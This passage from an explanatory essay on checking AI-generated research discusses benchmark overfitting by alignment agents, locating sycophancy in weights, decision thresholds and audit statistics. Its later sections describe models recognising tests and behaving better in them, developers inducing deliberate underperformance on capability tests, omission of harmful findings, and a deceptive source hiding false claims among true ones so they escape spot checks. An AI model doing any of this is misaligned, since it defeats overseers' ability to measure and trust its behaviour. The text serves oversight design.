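| Lowest-ranked method | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle method | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in audit scores came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Between the middle and the top, benchmark scores kept rising but audit scores hardly changed. The agents may have made these later gains by fitting the benchmarks rather than by making the model safer. Chen and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because four methods for each failure are too few to rule out a small further gain in audit scores.

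The check on the models' other abilities was weak. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, they could detect only large drops, which for following instructions meant more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, but the instruction-following score fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. The results are not fully independent, because the ten cases involved only five models, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. When the researchers revised the paper as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they dropped "reliably" from the title and wrote that the methods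 "largely" preserve general ability.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is a promising result from about 2,400 training examples, but the agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer a separate test. The 65 per cent is also the best of more than 50 attempts.

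### Finding a behaviour in a model's weights

An agent can also make a claim about how a model works inside. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three pairs of small language models. In each pair, one model learned to answer questions correctly and the other learned to agree with whatever answer the user suggested. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of both models and asked which one was sycophantic and where in the network the difference was. Claude could do calculations on the weights but could not run the models.

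Claude picked the right model in all six attempts. It also named an attention head, a component that determines how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one. Before the experiment, Kundu had written down a criterion for checking whether the head was the right one. On 200 prompts that Claude never saw, the share of the head's attention that went to the user's suggestion had to be at least twice as large in the sycophantic model as in the honest one, and at least 0.10 higher.

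None of the six locations passed. The heads attended more to the suggestion in the sycophantic models, but only about 0.08 of their attention went to it, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 in the honest ones. When Claude could also look at the models' attention on prompts it wrote itself, it again picked the right model six times, and all six locations passed.

So an agent can correctly pick the faulty model even when its account of where the fault lies fails a test. The locations that failed may still be partly right, because Claude claimed that those heads copy the suggested answer, and a test of attention cannot settle that. The locations that passed may not cause the sycophancy. Kundu could check both claims by switching off the named heads and seeing whether the model stops agreeing with the user. The six correct picks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only three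 pairs of models, and guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

Another of Kundu's experiments shows why an overseer should also test cases where the obvious answer is wrong. Claude was given parts of three models and had to work out whether each had learned from English, Japanese in Roman letters, or the programming language Python. It identified the English model correctly all five times, but it also answered "English" every time for the other two, so its success was no evidence that it could read the weights.

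### Why a benchmark is weaker than a diagnosis

Kundu knew which models were sycophantic because he had made them that way. Researchers don't have known answers like these for a model that a company wants to release, so they use benchmarks as a substitute.

Diagnoses can be wrong too, as the billing codes for sepsis were, but doctors can often check them with a biopsy or by waiting to see how the illness develops. A tumour also does not behave differently because someone is testing for it. A benchmark for honesty has neither advantage. MASK, which the August study used to measure deception, counts a model as lying if it contradicts under pressure what it says when asked neutrally. The definition is sensible, but a model could get a perfect score and still mislead people by leaving things out, or get one by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

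Optimising for a benchmark can also make it a worse measure of what it stands for. Unlike the search for the forty proteins, which did not change who was ill, training a model to do well on a safety benchmark changes the model, and may raise its score without making it safer in any useful way. Chen and colleagues saw this when agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring method scored 48, more than twice the score of the best acceptable method, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and had a check for it, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections, but they could not have had a check for a side effect that nobody expected.

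Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the problem gets worse as systems become more capable. Researchers cannot safely give an advanced AI system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to judge how much a benchmark or laboratory experiment reveals about behaviour in real use. There is no clear standard for judging this well. In most sciences, researchers eventually discover a bad judgement from later results, but here they might discover it only after a company has released a dangerous system.

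They also warn against treating results that share an assumption as independent. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, they could all be wrong about one time in ten. Agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, as are monitors and auditors built from the same family of models.

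Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because of this argument. They originally wrote that the work was comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the revision, they refer instead to benchmarks that people specify in advance. The new wording is more accurate, because people still had to decide what to measure and what counted as success. They also acknowledge that their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model will behave in use, that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

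An overseer can partly make up for this by testing the agents on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving the agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training ended, or tasks that an expert can mark but a non-expert cannot. Training a fault into a model, as Kundu did, also provides a known answer. But a deliberate fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

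### "Alien science"

Wen and colleagues use the term "alien science" for discoveries by AI agents that people would not have thought of and may be unable to verify. They do not think the agents have reached that point. Understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. Even a method they describe as alien is fairly easy to explain. It keeps the half of the training examples where the teacher's judgement best fits its judgements of similar examples. The student's internal measure of similarity determines which examples those are. The method had a PGR of 0.75.

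They do expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. Anthropic adds that the ideas could also be corrupted in ways that are hard to catch. This would be a bigger problem for claims about honesty than for the forty proteins, which a hospital can check against diagnoses. When the outcome is only a benchmark score, people need to understand the method to judge whether it improved the model or just the score.

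Wen and colleagues suggest adding "legibility training", which would reward agents for work that people can follow, but they do not say how to score legibility. The methods papers in the August study are a step in this direction. A monitor compared each paper with the agent's program and rejected any paper that left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. Chen and colleagues also propose training agents to reveal more faithfully what they are doing, so monitors can detect cheating more easily.

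Rewarding agents for explanations that people like could teach them to write ones that are convincing but wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if agents learn from human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people do not notice. It would be safer to score an explanation by what a reader can do with it, such as rebuilding the method from the paper alone and getting the same result, or predicting which models the method will fail on. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for large bodies of AI research. One agent condenses the research into a few new results that people could check, and its score depends on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from those results.

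## Decide how far to rely on a pattern nobody can explain

After several tests, the hospital may be fairly confident in the forty proteins, but it will not be certain. How confident it needs to be depends on what it plans to do with them. It needs more confidence to make decisions about surgery, where a mistake can shorten a patient's life by years, than to run an experiment, where failure wastes some money.

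### Match the evidence to the cost of being wrong

Let p be the probability that the pattern is sound, V the value of using it if it is, and L the loss from using it if it isn't. On average, using the pattern is worthwhile if pV is at least (1 − p)L, which means

p ≥ L / (V + L)

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies this rule to AI-written documents that someone has only partly checked. If the loss would be three times the gain, the overseer needs to be at least 75 per cent sure.

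The probability has to be for the specific claim that justifies using the pattern. For example, the Galleri blood test does predict cancer, but its trial did not show the fall in late-stage diagnoses that would have justified screening everyone.

The loss also depends on how soon an error would show. Suppose a false pattern does three times as much harm each month as a sound one does good, and the hospital plans to use it for five years. If an error would take all five years to show, the hospital needs to be 75 per cent sure that the pattern is sound. If an error would show within two months and the hospital would then stop, it risks two months of harm for sixty months of benefit, so it needs to be only 6/(60 + 6), or about 9 per cent, sure. This assumes that the harm per month is the same in both cases. Stopping early also cannot undo some harms, such as the removal of an organ, which is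 more serious than an unnecessary scan.

An overseer can turn this into a procedure:

1. Name the exact use, including who acts on the result and which patients it covers.
2. Estimate the gain if the claim is true and the loss if it is false, allowing for how long an error would go unnoticed and how much of the harm the hospital could repair.
3. Calculate the required probability and compare it with what the tests support.
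4. If the evidence falls short, run another test or reduce the possible loss, for example by starting with 200 patients or choosing an action that is easier to reverse.
5. Before starting, decide what to monitor and which results would end the use.

The formula compares using the pattern now with never using it. If another test would be quick and cheap, waiting for its result may be better than either option.

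### Three uses of the forty proteins

The ratios in this table are only illustrations, and a real hospital would have to argue about them.

| Use | Loss if the pattern is false | When the error would show | Loss ÷ gain | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next experiment | A few months of laboratory work | When the experiment ends | 0.1 | 9% |
| Advise a doctor | Needless scans, and false reassurance for people who are ill | Over months or years, as diagnoses come in | 3 | 75% |
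| Start or stop treatment without review | Serious harm to many patients | Perhaps never, if nobody looks | 999 | 99.9% |

In the earlier example of a million patterns, 29 per cent of those that had passed two replications were real. That is enough to justify an experiment, even though nobody can explain the pattern. If some of these patterns were artifacts, the figure would fall to 19 per cent, which would still be enough.

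Using the score to advise doctors requires more evidence. In the version of that example with artifacts, the share of patterns that were real rose above 75 per cent only after a test at a hospital with a different blood-drawing schedule. So before showing the score to doctors, the hospital should have a test result from a hospital with different practices. If doctors will change treatment because of the score, the hospital also needs evidence that the change helps patients, preferably from a randomised trial.

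A doctor's review reduces the loss only if the doctor has other information and uses it. A doctor who sees a score but no symptoms has little basis for overruling the score. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a field experiment in which consultants worked on a management problem beyond an AI system's abilities. Those who used the system were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who did not.

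The ratio for acting without review is high partly because the gain is small. Compared with advising a doctor, acting without review saves the hospital only the doctor's time, and it gives up the best chance of noticing a mistake. None of the tests described so far would support 99.9 per cent confidence. The hospital could instead automate only harmless steps, such as booking a second blood test for people with high scores.

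### What a clean record proves

People often defend an opaque system by pointing out that it has never failed. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce such a run at least 5 per cent of the time is close to

3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 successes in a row, the true rate could still be 1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 failures among the next 100,000 patients.

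| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Time needed at 500 patients a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Under 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 500 years |

A single failure during testing would raise the last requirement from 3 million trials to about 4.7 million. If the hospital notices only half of all failures, every number in the second column doubles. Testing alone therefore cannot rule out a rare disaster in any reasonable time. The hospital has to prevent it in some other way, such as by setting a maximum dose that the system cannot change.

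The trials also have to be independent and typical of later use. Three hundred samples from one week, all processed with the same batch of chemicals, cannot show what a bad batch would do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study's findings as information about one combination of model version, task and group of users.

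A small change in the samples can greatly weaken the assurance that a long record provides. Suppose a hospital has used the pattern on 3,000 patients without a failure, and then 5 per cent of its patients start coming from a clinic that uses a different kind of blood tube. If nobody knows how the pattern performs on those samples, it could fail on all of them. The upper bound on the overall failure rate then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the new clinic. The hospital can keep the old record but needs a separate one for the new tubes.

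### When the source may be deceptive

So far, we have assumed that test cases are a fair sample of real cases. They aren't if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, and many language models can often recognise one. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a 2025 experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites research which found that developers could prompt or train models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities.

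Suppose a system misbehaves in 10 per cent of real cases but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Each test then has only a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, and it has a 74 per cent chance of passing 30 in a row. If it could not recognise tests, that chance would be 4 per cent. Passing 300 tests in a row would suggest a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, when the real rate is ten times that. If the system recognised every test, its passes would give no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

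Once the hospital has written out the forty-protein formula and runs it with its own script, the arithmetic is the same in a test and in the clinic, whatever the goal of the system that proposed it. An AI agent that keeps making decisions may still behave differently in a test than in use, and so may the AI models that researchers test on alignment benchmarks.

For such an agent, the overseer can audit real cases instead of staging tests. The hospital records everything the agent does, and experts later examine a random sample of cases. The agent cannot behave better in the audited cases, because they are chosen only after it has acted. The 3/n bound then applies to real use during that period, at least for failures the experts can recognise. The audit offers little protection against an agent that waits for one rare opportunity.

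A source can also mislead by choosing what to report. If someone else holds the outcomes for the test data, the source at least cannot pick out false patterns that happen to pass the test.

Custody of the data does not reveal what the source left out. A system could truthfully report that a drug shrinks tumours and omit its finding that the drug damages the heart. An auditor who checked every claim in that report would find no errors. Auditors therefore need a log of every analysis the system ran, written by software that the system cannot alter, so that they can compare a sample of the results with the report. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper, asks for workflows that outsiders can observe by default. It points out that scientific checks have relied on contributors being people whom others can question and punish. A company may stay honest under the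 threat of an audit because it has a reputation to protect, but there is less reason to expect the same of an AI agent.

Long reports weaken audits too. Suppose a report contains 40 claims, two of them false, and an auditor checks five at random. The probability of missing both false claims is

C(38, 5) / C(40, 5) ≈ 0.76

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If the auditor thought beforehand that the report was equally likely to be entirely true or to contain two false claims, a clean audit raises its chance of being true only from 50 to 57 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent would take five checks for a report of 10 claims, but 40 checks for a report of 80. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the effect on sets of claims from fact-checking datasets, though with an auditor who never made mistakes. A dishonest source could take advantage of it by surrounding two false claims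 with dozens of true ones. The overseer can respond by asking which few claims the decision depends on and checking all of those.

### Where to spend scarce checks

A check is worth most when it could change a decision. A perfect check would prevent an expected loss of (1 − p)L if the overseer was about to use the pattern, or recover an expected gain of pV if the overseer was about to reject it. Both values are largest when p is at the threshold between using and rejecting the pattern. With a gain (V) of 1 and a loss (L) of 3, checking a claim that is 75 per cent likely to be true (p = 0.75) is worth 0.75, while checking one that is 98 per cent likely is worth 0.06. If the loss were 10, checking the second claim would be worth 0.20.

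To use this rule, overseers need an easy way to estimate p for untested claims. A US defence research agency funded the largest attempt to find one, a project called SCORE. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results. SCORE drew on 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Its researchers tried to replicate 164 of them and succeeded with 49 per cent. The effects they found were on average less than half the original size.

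Two groups had forecast the results. One discussed each claim before estimating the chance that it would replicate, and the other traded bets on the outcomes. The discussion group was right 76 per cent of the time and the betting group 78 per cent, while always predicting failure would have been right about half the time. Those figures use the measure most favourable to each method. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, which covers 37 of the replications, reports 68 per cent for discussion and 73 per cent for betting.

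None of SCORE's three AI methods could reliably predict which claims would replicate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) explains that the systems were designed to predict the experts' judgements rather than to predict replication directly. The project also began in 2019, before today's language models existed.

Newer systems do better. The Center for Open Science ran a three-round public contest starting in 2025 and scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

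| Round | Claims tested | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different project, so it was a harder test of whether the forecasts transfer. Its results cover few claims and only each team's best model, so they probably overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Even so, a laboratory that could test only a fifth of these claims would confirm about a third more of them by testing the top-rated fifth than by choosing at random. A 61 per cent chance is high enough for choosing an experiment but too low for advising a doctor. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues,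 2026) likewise concludes that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

*The Verification Bottleneck*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposes using prediction markets, statistical thresholds and a search for anomalies to decide which AI-generated claims people check first. Each claim would have a status based on how thoroughly people have checked it, with explicit conditions for raising or lowering that status. For the forty proteins, the lowest status might permit only further experiments, and a successful test at an independent hospital might raise it to one that permits using them to advise doctors. The paper's abstract reports no trial of the system.

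Triage is weaker when the source may be deceptive, because a system that knows which claims get checked can put its errors in the others. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes directing some human checks to neglected research as well as to uncertain and consequential claims. This helps, but the overseer should also choose some checks at random.

### AI reviewers and debate

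AI systems can do some of the checking themselves. *The Verification Bottleneck* says that current AI finds only 21 per cent of the errors in manuscripts, but that figure is out of date. It comes from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025). *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of newer systems on 29 of the errors from the same collection, all in mathematics or computer science. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55 per cent of them, and a review agent that examines a paper section by section found 90 per cent. Part of the rise comes from changes to the test, which used only errors in equations and proofs and had more lenient marking.

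Two studies from November 2026 planted errors in papers to test AI reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), the best systems caught 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 per cent in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of objections to the unaltered papers were false. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measurements. In earlier trials, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of planted errors (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026).

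Adding reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a faulty proof that GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the repaired proof, but a different checker, OSVerify, then found an error that broke it.

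AI gatekeepers can also be too lenient or too strict. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge research proposals. On average, the models approved 74 per cent of the unsound ones. Stricter instructions reduced these approvals but made the models reject many more sound proposals.

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, tested groups of AI agents that check their own claims. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, the agents answered "uncertain" so often that in many conditions nobody could calculate a false discovery rate. With GPT-5.4, they accepted nearly every claim, and 75 per cent of the claims they accepted were false. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the exact rates matter less than how the agents failed. A system that accepts nothing makes no false discoveries, so an overseer should check how often it answers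 "uncertain" as well as how often it is wrong. An "uncertain" answer is useful if it leads to a new test, but harmful if the hospital treats it as a rejection.

In debate, another method of oversight, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges which is right. The judge may find it easier to recognise a flaw that a debater points out than to find one alone. In the hospital's case, one debater might point out that nobody recorded when the nurses drew the blood. That would be valuable, but further argument could not establish the missing times, so someone would have to draw more blood and record when they did.

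Reviewers and debaters can judge arguments and existing data, but they cannot produce new data. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) therefore argues that AI critics should design experiments that would distinguish a claim from its rivals, as well as reanalyse old data. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* makes the related objection that iterated amplification, a method in which people supervise hard tasks with AI help, was built for tasks with checkable answers and does not suit open-ended scientific claims.

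### Monitoring and withdrawal

Hospitals often start using a system without a plan to check whether it still works. According to *The Open-Box Fallacy*, in a 2024 review of 692 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market, the documents for only 62 included a prospective study of how the device performs after release.

Each week the hospital can check the average level of each of the forty proteins and the share of people with positive scores. A change of kit or of blood-drawing hours would probably show up in these figures long before any wrong diagnosis did. Over the following months, the hospital can compare the scores with diagnoses. Doctors need to examine a random sample of people with low scores too, because otherwise the people the test missed will be counted as healthy until they fall ill.

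A withdrawal rule needs a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the hospital can accept a failure rate of 1 per cent and examines 300 random cases a month. It would expect about three failures and might suspend the test if it finds eight or more. If the failure rate is still 1 per cent, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 1 per cent of months, or roughly one year in eight. If the rate has risen to 4 per cent, the first month's sample has about a 91 per cent chance of triggering it. The e-values described earlier would let the hospital check after every case without false alarms building up.

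Some events, such as a new version of the formula, a new measuring kit or a new group of patients, should suspend the test regardless of how many failures have been counted. One death that the test clearly caused might be another. *The Open-Box Fallacy* calls for a named person to make the decision and a record of how long it takes to act after a result crosses a limit. That person should not work for the company that sells the test.

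If the protein test stops working at one clinic, the hospital can limit it to research use there while it looks for the cause, and let doctors elsewhere keep using it. The hospital also has to maintain its older way of diagnosing the disease, with staff who still know how to use it, or the new test will be very hard to withdraw.
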